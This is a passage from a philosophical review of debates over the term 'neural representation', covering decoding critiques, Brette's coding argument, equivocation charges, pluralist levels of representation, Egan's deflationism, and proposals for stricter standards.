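Ritchie and colleagues argue against the fourth claim. Most researchers already distrust nonlinear classifiers, which can extract information that the brain could not. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are also "informationally greedy", meaning they exploit any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Suppose a region responds only to brightness, and 80% of the face pictures in an experiment are bright, compared with 20% of the house pictures. A classifier that labels a picture "face" whenever the region responds strongly is right 80% of the time, although the region responds the same way to a bright house as to a bright face. Experimenters can match the pictures for brightness, but they can only control for the differences they think of.

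Ritchie and colleagues draw their main example from V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals. Cells in V1 that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns, and fMRI decoding can recover the orientation of a striped pattern from activity in V1. But a typical voxel is more than 2 millimetres across, too coarse to pick out the pattern of activity across columns. Researchers have proposed explanations for why decoding still works. Voxels may sample the columns unevenly and so have slight orientation preferences. V1 may also have a large-scale bias towards certain orientations at certain places in its map of the visual field. Another possibility is that the classifier uses responses to the edges of the stimulus.

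In this example the dictum's conclusion is true, since V1 does represent orientation. But the classifier's success may have little to do with the columns, so it would be a poor reason to believe that conclusion if nobody already knew about the columns.

Most cells in area V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the cells in V1 are sensitive to motion at all. Yet one fMRI study by Seymour and colleagues classified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+, so choosing the area with the best decoding would misidentify the one that specialises in motion. Failed decoding can also mislead. Dubois and colleagues compared fMRI with recordings from single neurons in the face-responsive areas of macaque monkeys. In the areas nearest the front of the brain, fMRI decoding could not identify whose face the monkey saw, although the recordings showed that the neurons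 strongly represent it.

These cases show that decoding accuracy is a poor guide to where the brain represents something and in what form. None of them involves a feature that researchers can decode from a region that clearly does not represent it. The problem is still serious, because researchers most need to infer representation from decoding in regions they know little about.

One reply is to count a decoding result as evidence of representation only if it also predicts behaviour. Ritchie and colleagues think this helps but isn't enough. V1 activity has predicted whether people were experiencing a visual illusion, although V1 mainly encodes simple features such as luminance and orientation. Ritchie and colleagues think this activity modulates later stages, which determine what people do. A region can also carry information that correlates with the information used in a decision without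 contributing to the decision. Experiments on decodable but unused information test this possibility directly.

The best reply is that the dictum concerns evidence, and imperfect evidence can still be good. Its strength depends on how often classifiers succeed when the brain does not use the information. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a region uses information about some feature, and a classifier would succeed 90% of the time if the region does. If the classifier would succeed only 10% of the time otherwise, success raises the probability of use from 50% to 90%. If it would succeed 60% of the time otherwise, success raises the probability only to 60%.

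Ritchie and colleagues give good reasons to expect that classifiers often decode information the brain doesn't use, but they don't estimate how often. The strength of decodability as evidence of representation depends on that rate. Because nobody knows it, they have shown that researchers can't assume the evidence is strong. They also allow that decoding can support a claim about representation when other evidence points the same way. Their flat statement that the dictum is false goes further than their examples do, unless it means only that decoding isn't strong evidence by itself.

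In *Locating representations in the brain*, Bryce Gessell, Benjamin Geib and Felipe De Brigard argue that MVPA falls short even as evidence for representation in a minimal sense, in which the activity merely varies with the stimulus. Their reasons are that experimenters struggle to vary the features of their categories independently, and that a failure to decode is hard to interpret. Richer notions of representation raise the further problem that some features always occur together. Every animal with a heart also has a kidney, so a classifier that sorts animals by one sorts them equally well by the other, and its success can't show which the brain represents. In the same collection, Adina Roskies is more hopeful about RSA. She thinks researchers can infer only so much from similarities between patterns, but considers RSA a powerful tool in combination with other techniques.

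### 3. The experimenter has the stimulus and the brain does not

An experimenter who fits a decoder has a record of both what the neuron did on each trial and what was on the screen. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019), the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that the brain has no such record of the stimuli. It receives spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, and cannot compare them with what the experimenter showed. A code is informative only to someone who knows what its symbols refer to, and when a neuroscientist reports that a neuron encodes a face, the neuroscientist is the one with that knowledge.

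Brette also argues that the code depends on details of the experiment that the neural signal doesn't carry. Suppose the face neuron's usual firing rates hold only in normal light, and in dim light it fires on 40% of face trials and 5% of house trials. The old rule, under which silence means "house", would miss 60% of the faces in dim light. An experimenter who sees that the light is dim can refit her decoder, but a cell that receives only this neuron's spikes cannot tell a face in dim light from a house. "This neuron encodes faces" is therefore true only under certain conditions, and the cell receives no information about whether they hold.

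Brette's remaining objection is that talk of codes imposes a one-way sequence on the brain, from stimulus to signal to readout. In his view, influence in the brain is circular, and spikes are timed actions on other cells.

The commentaries published with Brette's article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* disagreed about its implications. David Barack and Andrew Jaegle argued that Brette misdescribes the causal claims researchers make when they analyse coding, and that breaking a system into parts in this way is a legitimate and essential method. De-Wit, Ekroll and colleagues accepted much of the complaint but blamed the assumptions surrounding information theory rather than the theory itself. They argued that neuroscientists are not critical enough about who or what receives a neural signal. In the case of the severed neuron, the only receiver is the person who measures the information.

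The best reply to Brette is that a brain can learn to use a signal without ever seeing the stimulus independently, because its actions have consequences. If the monkey gets juice when it presses "face" for a face, the reward can adjust the connection between neuron and lever. Evolution can make similar adjustments over generations. *Locating representations in the brain* gives the example of the paramecium, a single-celled organism. When a paramecium nears an obstacle, the disturbance bends the hair-like cilia on its surface. This changes the voltage across its membrane, and the paramecium swims backwards until it is clear. It has no independent access to the obstacle either, but its response to the signal usually gets it away. On teleological theories, which tie content to biological function, the way the organism uses the signal makes it a signal of obstacles. Ruth Millikan, a founder of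 this approach, argues that neuroscience needs no new theory of representation, only more work on who or what uses the alleged representations.

Jerry Fodor denied that a paramecium has representations, because it cannot help responding as it does, and Ramsey's worry about relays applies to it too. But the example is enough to answer the strongest form of Brette's argument, because it shows that a system can use a regular connection between a signal and the world without the experimenter's knowledge. Brette's argument still succeeds against the common shortcut of assuming that the brain uses a code because an experimenter could fit it. The experimenter fits the code in one setting, with the answers at hand, so it may not be one that any part of the brain uses.

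### 4. The same word appears in the evidence and in the explanation

So far the critics have shown that the thin sense establishes little, but a modest claim misleads nobody who recognises that it is modest. The equivocation argument supplies the missing charge. It accuses researchers of reasoning like this:

1. A decoder recovers information about faces from a region, so the region represents faces.
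2. An animal recognises faces because some part of its brain represents them.
3. So the region explains how the animal recognises faces.

The first line is true if "represents" has the thin sense. The second is plausible only in the thick sense, because a state that the animal never uses cannot explain the animal's behavior. The conclusion follows only if "represents" has the same sense throughout.

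In a podcast discussion transcribed in Middlebrooks (2025), *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?*, Rosa Cao, a philosopher trained in neuroscience, is happy for different subfields to use the word as they like. She says the "only bad part" is moving between the senses and pretending to have an explanation. John Krakauer, a neuroscientist, wants neuroscientists to stop using the word for mere information. He thinks they take a word for something whole people can do, such as think about something, apply it to neurons, and suppose they are on the way to an explanation.

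Krakauer's best example is the stretch reflex, in which a muscle contracts when something stretches it. Sensors in the muscle respond to its position and velocity, but he thinks Charles Sherrington, who did classic work on the reflex, rarely said that they represent either. When neuroscientists find the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex during a more cognitive task, they call it a "representation". If Krakauer is right, the topic of the experiment prompts the word, since the evidence is no stronger. Machery called this claim plausible, and the text analysis that he and Favela have suggested could test it.

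The participants disagreed about who gets misled. Frances Egan, a philosopher, thinks the worst offenders are philosophers who cite neuroscience as though it had explained how brain states can be about things. Cao also worries about philosophers who treat mentions of "neural representations" in the literature as grounds for talking about thoughts and experiences. Favela is more concerned about the public and funding bodies, who may take the word literally when they hear that an artificial network "hallucinates". In *Intro to the Symposium*, which introduces a set of papers on representation in neuroscience and AI, Sprevak and Fallon suggest that people are misled because they learn what representations are from maps, diagrams and writing, then carry the same assumptions over to states inside a brain or an AI system.

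Machery partly defended neuroscientists, arguing that their hesitation over "represents" in the survey suggests they distinguish it from causal language. Krakauer answered that a questionnaire prompts people to draw a distinction they ignore in their everyday work. Both could be right, and neither cited a study of what neuroscientists actually write.

### Is the motor cortex part of the concept of kicking?

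Favela and Machery suggest that an imprecise concept of representation can feed fruitless debates, such as one over what concepts are made of. Brain areas for movement and perception sometimes become active when people retrieve and use concepts. Reading the word "kick", for instance, may raise activity in the part of the motor cortex that controls the leg. Researchers such as Kiefer and Pulvermüller (2012) take such findings to support the view that concepts are partly made up of the brain's systems for perception and action. Critics such as Mahon and Caramazza (2008) hold that the activity is incidental and is not the conceptual representation itself.

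Both sides can accept that the leg area represents kicking in the thin sense. If its activity differs between "kick" and "pick", a decoder could use the difference to guess which word the person read. This doesn't settle whether the activity is part of the concept. Some people's mouths water when they read "lemon", so an observer who measured their saliva could guess better than chance whether they had read "lemon" or "chair". But nobody thinks that the salivary glands are part of the concept of a lemon. The critics can likewise say that the person understands "kick" elsewhere in the brain and that activity then spreads to the leg area.

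To support the stronger view, a researcher would need evidence that the motor activity contributes to understanding. Timing might help, because activity that begins only after a person has understood the word can't have contributed to understanding it. Early activity could still be a by-product, though. A better test would be to disrupt the leg area and see whether people have more trouble understanding "kick" than "pick". Even a positive result could be disputed. A slight delay in understanding "kick" might mean that the disruption had spread to wherever the concept is. If people with a damaged leg area lost some sense of what kicking feels like but could still define the word and use it correctly, the two sides could disagree about whether those people had lost part of the concept.

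According to Favela and Machery, the controversy is unlikely to end until researchers make clear what it means for a brain pattern to be a representation and how to measure it. This is only partly right. Experiments could show whether understanding depends on motor activity even if neuroscientists still disagreed about the definition, because that question can be stated without the word "representation". A clearer definition would matter if the answer were known and people still disagreed about what to include in the concept.

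The dispute also weakens the charge that the whole field equivocates. Moving from "active during retrieval" to "part of the concept" would be an example of that equivocation, but two cognitive scientists, Mahon and Caramazza, objected to that inference in the scientific literature.

### How good is the evidence that researchers make the slide?

The most concrete evidence comes from Ritchie and colleagues, who anticipated the reply that no working scientist believes the decoder's dictum. They list six examples, three from reviews and three from individual studies, covering fMRI, single-cell recordings, and EEG and MEG, which measure brain activity from outside the skull. One, Kamitani and Tong's early study of orientation decoding, suggests extending the method to "many types of mental content". Another, a study of monkeys, says its approach could characterise "the information represented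 in a cortical area".

The second quotation is ambiguous. If "represented" has the thin sense, decoding does reveal the information represented in an area. To show that the paper equivocates, a critic would have to show that it goes on to draw a conclusion about what the brain does with that information. The reference to mental content is more suspicious, because it seems to imply more than a correlation, but it concerns future uses of the method.

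The best evidence that the thin sense misleads comes from an article by Kriegeskorte and Kievit. On one page they interpret neural activity as having the function of representing content, with the ultimate aim of producing successful behaviour. On the next they count a property as "explicitly represented" if one can read it out with a linear combination of neural activities. A region could meet this second definition without playing any role in the brain, whereas the first description requires one. This makes equivocation possible, though a reader who notices the technical definition can keep the two senses apart.

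Ritchie and colleagues chose these examples to make a point, and they acknowledge that other studies do not fit. Several studies they mention decoded stimuli from V1 and concluded only that attention, expectation or memory affects processing there. Seymour and colleagues did not draw strong conclusions from the surprising difference between V1 and V5/MT+, because the two areas may differ in their underlying organisation. Nobody has counted how many decoding papers are this cautious.

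The other evidence is weaker. In the podcast, Krakauer read out the phrase "neurons represent the formation of decisions" from a paper he would not name, and said that confused students had come to him. *Locating representations in the brain* says that what scientists mean by the word is often unclear, and that when it is clear, they mean something like a causal or correlational relation, but this is an impression of the field. Machery warned that the podcast panel was a biased sample, because everyone on it was in some way sceptical about neural representation. The surveys did not ask scientists what they would conclude from an experiment.

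The charge that the word misleads is partly a claim about readers, and evidence about them is even scarcer. Researchers could test the claim fairly easily by giving two groups of neuroscientists the same decoding result, described to one group as showing that a region "represents" faces and to the other as showing that it "carries information about" faces. Each group would then estimate the likelihood that silencing the region would impair face recognition. If the first group gave higher estimates, the word would be leading readers to expect more than the evidence supports.

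## The case that the thin sense is harmless

Defenders of scientists' usage answer the charge of equivocation in different ways. Some say that "represents" has a modest technical meaning, and that a researcher who uses it claims nothing more. Others say that different research projects need different concepts of representation, and that the thin one suits some of them. Frances Egan holds that talk of what a brain state is about lies outside the scientific theory, so loose talk cannot make the theory false. In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, a Brains Blog summary of their paper, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue that neuroscience is too unfinished for anyone to settle what the word means.

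Nobody can consistently hold all of these views. Stipulating that "represents" means "carries information" gives the word one exact meaning, which Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa think is premature. It also rules out misrepresentation, which Egan's account allows.

### Stipulation

A physicist will say that a person who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does no work on it. This misleads nobody in a physics department, because "work" has a technical meaning in mechanics. One can defend "represents" in the same way:

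1. A field may give an ordinary word a technical meaning, as long as its members know what that meaning is.
2. In some fields, "this state represents X" means only that the state carries information about X.
3. So a researcher in such a field who reports that a layer represents the picture claims only that.
4. A critic who wants her to show that the network uses the layer, or that the layer could be wrong, is asking for evidence of something she did not claim.

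The argument is strongest in machine learning, where much of the research on representations needs only the thin sense. Suppose a network is shown four pictures equally often (a bright face, a dark face, a bright house and a dark house) and has to tell faces from houses. Identifying the picture takes 2 bits, 1 of which is relevant to the task. Layer A responds differently to each picture, so it carries both bits. Layer B responds only to whether the picture shows a face, and layer C only to whether it is bright, so each carries 1 bit.

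Machine learning researchers call a representation sufficient if it contains all the task-relevant information in the input, and minimal if it contains nothing else. If layer A is sufficient, layer B is both sufficient and minimal, and layer C is neither, all three are still representations. An engineer can explain why B is the best for the task without considering what later layers do.

She can compare formats in the same way. Layer A might have one unit that distinguishes faces from houses and another that distinguishes bright pictures from dark ones. Or its first unit might respond to bright faces and dark houses, and its second to brightness. Both versions carry 2 bits, but in the second version neither unit alone gives any information about whether the picture shows a face. Researchers call the first version disentangled, though they disagree on how to define the term in general. Baker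 and colleagues see it as an advantage of the thin sense that people can study such properties without first arguing about whether a state must have them to count as a representation.

Some neuroscientists mean even less by the word. In the podcast discussion, Middlebrooks, a neuroscientist, said that his colleagues often use "representation" to mean only the shape of the activity they have measured. If they plot the activity of many neurons and the points fall near a curved surface, that surface is "the representation". This usage doesn't involve a stimulus, let alone a use or an error.

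Defining "representation" in the thin sense prevents misunderstanding only among people who keep to that definition, and the ratings that Favela and Machery collected suggest that neuroscientists as a group have not adopted it. Baker and colleagues observe that when neuroscientists interpret a correlation as a neural code, readers often infer that later brain regions use the information.

Even in machine learning, the stipulation stops helping when researchers ask why a network does well rather than which representation is better. Montero and colleagues found that more disentangled representations did not necessarily help networks handle new combinations of familiar features, though many researchers had expected them to. The information in the representations and its format were not enough to predict what the networks would do.

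Comparisons between fields are also a problem, because a word's technical meaning in one field doesn't carry over to another. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that AI's concept of representation differs fundamentally from cognitive science's in how it treats content, misrepresentation and use. If they are right, a sentence such as "the network and the brain represent faces alike" may use "represent" in two senses at once, and neither field's stipulated definition covers it.

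### Pluralism and the three levels

Baker and colleagues think that "represents" means different things in different research projects, and that each meaning is justified by the questions it lets researchers ask. They do not claim that the word means "carries information". They sort its meanings into three levels, which visitors to their conference poster used to describe themselves.

At Level 1, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents her excitement. Researchers can apply this definition directly to data by looking for a dependence between stimuli and responses. But Level 1 doesn't settle what a state is about. A V1 cell that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a small piece of texture, and at Level 1 it represents all three. Level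 1 also has trouble with imagined scenes, because a state that depicts a unicorn can't depend on a real one. And because information runs in both directions, excitement also represents heart rate.

**Representations as usable (Level 2).** A state must carry information that bears on the system's goals, carry information in a format the system could use, or do both. The texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant to a rat looking for food, but becomes relevant if the rat tries to climb out. Linear decoding usually belongs at this level because the researcher makes an assumption about goals by choosing which variable to decode, and about format by using only a weighted sum.

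Level 2 can explain what the visual cortex achieves by processing the retina's signal, which Level 1 can't. By a theorem of information theory, processing a signal cannot add to the information it carries about its source, so the cortex can't contain more information about a picture than the retina sent it. If representing were only a matter of information, the cortex's processing would look pointless. At Level 2 it has a point, because it lets a simple readout extract information that it couldn't extract before. Baker and colleagues call this a "how possibly" explanation, because it shows how a system might be able to recognise objects.

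It also helps explain some errors. Suppose the fusiform face area responded to certain electrical outlets exactly as it does to faces. At Level 1 it would correctly represent something like "face or outlet". If a researcher assumes that the area's task is to find other people, the response to the outlet counts as a mistake.

However, the researcher supplies that assumption and chooses the decoder. Two people who disagree about what the rat is trying to do will disagree about what its brain represents. At Level 2 they cannot settle the disagreement or tell whether the state has any effect.

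At Level 3, representation as used, a state represents something only if it makes a difference to later processing or behaviour. Suppose someone watches a cloud of moving dots and judges which way most of them are going. Many cells respond to single dots or small clusters, and all of their responses could in principle help, but only the cells that influence the judgement represent the direction of motion at this level. Researchers can then give a "how actually" explanation, which describes what the system does rather than what it could do. They can also identify misuse, where a good signal leads to the wrong action because a later stage mishandles it. In machine learning, "neural stitching" works at this level. Researchers feed one network's internal activity into the later layers of another and test how well the second still performs.

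Causes are hard to isolate in a brain because stimulation often affects a whole region. Even when a state is known to have effects, its content may remain unclear. Neuroscientists have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a brain region, responds to small dark moving spots and mediates the frog's snap at its prey, but they still dispute whether this response means "food" or "small moving object".

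Baker and colleagues reject treating Level 3 as the goal and the other levels as steps towards it, even though each level seems to repair a fault in the one before. Their reason is that moving up a level means giving up some questions as well as gaining others. For example, someone who has memorised a sentence in a foreign language without understanding it has a stored pattern that does almost nothing for her until she starts to learn the language. A researcher who studies learning needs to count such states as representations, and Level 3 excludes them.

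Engineers who adapt a network trained on one task to another also need to know whether the right information is there in a convenient format, not whether the original network used it. The levels also don't each contain the one below. Researchers have recorded sequences of place-cell firing that trace paths a mouse has not taken. These may help the mouse plan, so they count at Level 2, although they carry no information about where it is now.

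The face neuron with the severed axon, which falls short only of Level 3, is irrelevant to explaining how the monkey recognises faces. But for someone building an implant that reads the monkey's brain and opens a door whenever the monkey sees a face, the severed neuron is as good as an intact one, so it is useful for her to be able to say that it carries the information she needs.

Baker and colleagues deny that one level is better in general, but one level is usually better for a given question. "How does this animal recognise faces?" requires evidence at Level 3, and no amount of evidence at Level 1 will answer it. Pluralism therefore doesn't justify a neuroscientist answering that question with a decoding result, even though engineers can get by with less.

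Baker and colleagues advise computer scientists to be precise about which concept they are using. They also warn that neuroscience may have a blind spot, because almost all the quantitative tools for comparing representations work at Levels 1 and 2. Rosa Cao tolerates the field's varied uses of the term on much the same condition of precision. On this view, the thin sense is harmless if authors label it, so the disagreement with critics such as Krakauer is largely about whether scientists can be trusted to do so.

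### Egan's deflation of content

Stipulators and pluralists treat "this cell represents an edge" as a factual claim and disagree about how strong it is. Egan thinks the mention of edges is not part of the theory. "How to Think About Mental Content" (2014) separates the mathematical content of a brain state from its cognitive content. Matthen, in his reply, *Representationalism Defended*, reports that she wants theories of mental content to cover only the mathematical kind. In her view, cognitive content is a "gloss", an explanatory comment that theorists add for practical reasons.

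A simplified example from vision shows the difference. Many cells early in the visual system respond to light in the centre of a small patch of the scene, and light around the centre suppresses them. Suppose each cell in a row takes the light at its own position and subtracts the average light at the two neighbouring positions. The left half of the scene is dim (10 units) and the right half is bright (50 units).

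| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Centre minus surround | – | 0 | −20 | +20 | 0 | – |

The cells' output is zero where the light is even and jumps from −20 to +20 where the light changes. The mathematical content of these states is the numbers and the function that relates them. A scientist can say which function the cells compute, and how their wiring computes it, without using the word "edge".

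She will probably say "edge" anyway, because in ordinary scenes sharp changes in light tend to occur at the edges of objects. If the same row of cells belonged to an animal in a place where nearly all sharp changes came from shadows, she would say that the cells represent the borders of shadows. An engineer could wire the same circuit to a row of thermometers along a pipe to find where hot water meets cold. The computation is the same in all three cases and only the gloss changes, so Egan concludes that the gloss is not part of the computational theory.

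It is easy to confuse this with the thin sense, because on both views "represents an edge" says less than it seems to. They are separate theses, and in places they conflict:

- In the thin sense, what a state represents is a matter of statistical fact. The cells represent edges, the borders of shadows and painted lines, all at the same time, because they carry information about each of them. On Egan's account, the theorist selects one of these, and she selects "edge" because she wants to explain how the animal sees objects.
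- In the thin sense, the cells cannot be wrong. On Egan's account, a theorist who has glossed them as representing edges can call their response to a shadow a misrepresentation. Allowing such verdicts is one of the main reasons for having the gloss.

One can therefore accept either view without the other. Dretske thought information was real and helped explain behaviour, so he could not have regarded "edge" as a mere gloss. Egan thinks neuroscientists in practice have only a causal or informational notion in mind, but she does not equate this notion with "aboutness".

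In the discussion that Middlebrooks hosted, Egan gave several reasons why neuroscientists use such a loaded word. The things they want to explain are described as successes and failures. People see the depth in a scene, or pick up a coffee cup without knocking it over. The neuroscientist's account of the mechanism contains only causes, and calling some of the states accurate or inaccurate representations connects that account to the success that needs explaining. She thinks this is why the word is common in neuroscience and absent from research on digestion, where nobody expects the outputs to be rational given the inputs. Calling states representations also picks out the part of a complicated causal chain that matters for the question at hand. Finally, she suggested that neuroscientists use the word because grant committees want to fund research on cognitive abilities.

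Egan disagrees with philosophers who want to reduce content to something physical. Her chapter *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* quotes Jerry Fodor's statement of that demand: "If aboutness is real, it must be something else." Nicholas Shea's book *Representation in Cognitive Science* is a recent attempt at such a reduction. In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan argues that the attempt fails because Shea's account can assign a state one definite content only by relying on practical considerations. She adds that this failure does no harm, because explanations in cognitive science do not strictly need content. In his published replies to reviewers, also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2019) resists the suggestion that contents on his account explain nothing. Matthen also disagrees with Egan's low estimate of cognitive content. He thinks the relation between the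 two kinds of content shows how a perceiver is related to her surroundings.

In the vision example, subtracting the surround is a good way to see objects only because light usually changes sharply where objects end, so an explanation of why the animal succeeds has to mention this fact about the world. Someone on Shea's side can say that the cells' link to edges is therefore part of the explanation, and that "edge" is more than a comment. Egan can answer that the theorist may state the fact about light and objects directly, without saying that anything represents anything. This is close to Ramsey's argument about receptors, but Egan keeps the word "representation" because it is useful outside the theory.

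Machery raised two further objections in the same discussion. First, many neuroscientists model how an ideal system would interpret its inputs and assess individual processing steps against that ideal, so accuracy seems to matter inside the science as well as outside it. Egan replied that doing a step well is different from being true of something. Second, the scientists in Machery's survey did not treat "represents" like causal language. This objection is weaker than it looks, since Egan does not say that "represents" and causal terms are interchangeable. On her view, "represents an edge" adds an evaluation, which a scientist might well hesitate to include in a short description of a fictional experiment.

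Deflation has two gaps as a defence of neuroscientists' everyday usage. First, a gloss comments on a theory, and in the vision example that theory specifies which function the cells compute. A typical decoding study has no such theory. It reports that a classifier can recover faces from activity in a region but does not identify what the region computes, so "represents" cannot be a harmless comment on that computation. Second, Egan's account shows only that the gloss leaves the theory intact, and a gloss can mislead readers even if every line of the theory is correct. If the gloss is meant to connect a mechanism with people's ability to see, readers will learn from it what the research has explained. When a study has found only a correlation, a gloss that suggests the connection is complete will mislead them.

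### Useful ambiguity

Egan's defence applies to sciences that already have a theory. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa start from the opposite situation. They argue that concepts do more than label what scientists have already established, because concepts also guide the search for new knowledge. What partly defines such a concept is its epistemic goal, the kind of knowledge that scientists hope to gain with it. For "neural representation" the goal is to explain how nervous systems carry out perception, memory, decision-making and other cognitive abilities. Their argument runs as follows:

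1. Scientists do not yet agree on what a successful explanation of a cognitive ability will look like.
2. They do not know whether the neural part of it will be single cells, whole networks or patterns that unfold over time. They do not know which features of the environment it will mention. Even the abilities, such as working memory, are open to several interpretations.
3. Until they know these things, they can't know which neural properties deserve to be called representations.
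4. So a precise definition now would be a guess, and it could lead them to abandon promising research.

They think philosophical analysis cannot solve this problem because the missing information is empirical. Ramsey wants to exclude states that merely detect something, and they reply on these grounds that scientists would be unwise to give up a line of research because of a contested philosophical argument. Their example of research changing the philosophy is deep learning, whose success led many people to take seriously representations that do not work like symbols. They also cite the biologist Günter Wagner on homology, the relation between body parts that descend from the same part in a common ancestor. Wagner wrote that defining a concept too early "has the unfortunate effect of suggesting precision where there is none."

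Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa still object to scientists who use "representation" only for social or professional gain, or without the aim of explaining a cognitive ability. They also reject a common defence of vague concepts, that vagueness helps researchers with different methods work together, because even if this is true, it doesn't tell scientists when the benefit outweighs the confusion. They instead justify the ambiguity as unavoidable for now.

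A commenter on the blog post was unsatisfied and asked how scientists will recognise a successful explanation if they don't know what one would look like. The commenter also thought homology was a poor comparison, because biologists who disagree about homology are arguing about biological facts, whereas "neural representation" brings meaning into a description of physical causes. On this view, more data about firing rates will never settle what something means, so the problem is a category error rather than an imprecision that research could reduce.

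The first objection is too strong. Doctors could tell that a treatment for a fever worked before they knew what a fever was, and neuroscientists could tell they were making progress on face recognition if they could predict which injuries will impair it. The second objection assumes that meaning can't consist of causal or biological facts, but Shea, Millikan and others are trying to show that it does.

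A more serious weakness is that neuroscientists are vaguer than the argument justifies. It gives a good reason to wait before deciding which neural properties count as representations, but no reason to be vague about what a particular experiment found. A researcher who is entirely unsure what representation is can still write that she decoded faces from a region with 90% accuracy and did not test whether the monkey uses the signal. "Decodable" is not an ambiguous word, and using it would not close off any line of research.

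Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa's example also counts against the thin sense. Pressing on a closed eye produces spots of light because cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. The cells therefore carry information about both, and in the thin sense they represent both. Yet scientists say that these cells represent light, but not that they represent pressure, because only the response to light is conventionally connected with seeing. If that is how scientists talk, their concept of representation is vague but already requires more than carrying information.

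### Does a scientific concept have to sort things?

Favela and Machery, however, concluded from the neutral answers in their survey that the brain sciences should reform or eliminate the concept of representation.

In his 2023 commentary, Richmond called Favela and Machery's findings important but objected to the last step of their argument. That step follows only if the concept contributes to science by sorting brain activity into representations and everything else, or if its contribution depends on such sorting. Scientists who study misinformation have borrowed the concept of a virus, along with mathematical models of how infections spread, without believing that rumours are literally viruses. Engineers who have modelled traffic jams with the mathematics of fluids don't believe that traffic is a fluid either. A survey that asked them whether it is would yield confusing answers and miss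 how the concept helps them. Richmond didn't claim that "representation" is similarly useful, only that Favela and Machery's evidence doesn't show otherwise.

He widened the criticism in *Experimental philosophy of science* (2026). He argues that philosophers who study scientific concepts ask almost exclusively which things a concept applies to and why. Ramsey and Shea do so when they say what makes something a representation, and Favela and Machery did so with a questionnaire. Concepts also direct attention, suggest questions and help researchers in different laboratories understand one another. In 1699, for example, John Craig gave probability a mathematical framework by describing it in Newton's vocabulary, with "velocities of suspicion" through a space of degrees of assent.

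Richmond wants experiments on what scientists can do with a concept, modeled on Tania Lombrozo's work on the concept of function. She described a toy system to one group of laypeople in terms of its mechanism and to another in terms of its functions, then asked both groups what caused what. The mechanism group seemed to think of a cause as something that passes on an influence, while the function group seemed to think of it as something without which the effect would not have happened.

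Richmond has support from outside the debate about the brain. In *Theoretical concepts as goal-derived concepts*, De Benedetto (2024) compares theoretical concepts to goal-derived concepts, such as "things to pack for a camping trip", which group things by a purpose. He questions the standard view in twentieth-century philosophy of science that theoretical concepts sort the world into kinds.

The logical point is sound, but the virus and fluid examples are less likely to mislead than "representation". Everyone who models a rumour as a virus knows what a virus is and that a rumour isn't one, so nobody concludes that a vaccine would stop it. Neuroscientists who write that a region represents faces give no sign of speaking figuratively, and nearly all of those in the survey said that cognition involves representations. If they mean it literally, it is fair to ask what they think it implies.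 Machery explained in the podcast that by "unclear" he and Favela mean that people who use the word commit themselves to little about what follows, for example about a representation's scale or function.

Directing attention can also do harm, and Machery thinks it does here. He said in the same discussion that even when scientists use "representation" with almost no content, the word inclines them towards some kinds of models of the brain and away from others. Harvey made a similar claim about AI in a comment on Favela and Machery's *Precis*. He believes that thinking in terms of representations led most researchers to build networks in which signals flow one way, from input to output, while a minority worked on networks with continuous feedback. Neither Machery nor Harvey offered systematic evidence. But both describe the kind of influence that Richmond says philosophers overlook, so Richmond's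 approach could end up supporting the critics.

Favela and Machery had meanwhile softened their position. In their *Precis*, published in January 2024, about three months after Richmond's commentary, they doubted both of their original remedies, reform and elimination. They thought reform was unlikely to succeed because neuroscientists take little notice of philosophers' work on representation and seem uninterested in clarifying the concept. They considered elimination impractical because the word is everywhere, and anyone who wants to abolish it would have to offer an alternative that the whole field could accept. So they gave more attention to a third option, an "epistemology of the imprecise", a phrase from the historian of science Hans-Jörg Rheinberger. The concept of a gene is also unclear by their standards, and its looseness may have helped biologists in different specialisms talk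 to each other.

According to Machery, the idea was an afterthought in the survey paper and grew more important in a later one, *The concept of representation in the brain sciences: The current status and ways forward*. Brain Inspired, the podcast that hosted the discussion, summarises the later paper as arguing that it may be fine for everyone to use the term in slightly different ways. Krakauer, in *Where did real representations go*, reads it more strongly, reporting that Favela and Machery think "representation" probably refers to nothing real and want scientists to be encouraged in their imprecision because it promotes comparisons between fields. He calls this "a sad fate for a concept as deep and important as representation". In his view, mental representations are real capacities that Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia can destroy, and a word vague enough to cover any correlation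 makes them harder to study.

Favela and Machery do not entirely agree. Favela told the podcast that he would still prefer to get rid of the term. Machery used to favour reform, but has come to doubt that philosophers can fix the meaning of a scientific word, because its users soon ignore or alter proposed definitions. Cao mentioned temperature as a concept that scientists had made precise. Machery accepted the example but noted that, according to the historian Hasok Chang, it took hundreds of years.

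Machery described the claim that imprecision is useful as speculative and "more of a gambit" than a full answer. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa's complaint that such defences name a benefit without weighing it against the harm also applies here. The comparison with genes would need support from historical work. Biologists with different ideas of a gene could often check their claims against the same breeding experiments and, later, the same stretches of DNA. Two neuroscientists who agree that a region represents faces may have less in common than the shared word suggests if one has decoded faces from it and the other has silenced it.

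## Proposals for stricter standards

Several proposals keep the word "representation" and specify what a researcher must show before using it. All of them require evidence that the system uses the information a state carries. They differ on what counts as use and on whether the state must be able to misrepresent.

### Correlation, cause and purpose

Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2022), in *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience*, describe the role that the word "representation" plays, and should play, in neuroscience. On their account, neural activity that represents something correlates with it, has a characteristic effect on behaviour, and serves a goal or purpose through that behaviour. A university news article about the paper, Penn Today's *defining neural representation*, gives the example of a mouse that sees a predator. Some of its neurons fire whenever it sees one (correlation),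 their firing makes it hide or run away (causal role), and hiding or running away keeps it alive (purpose).

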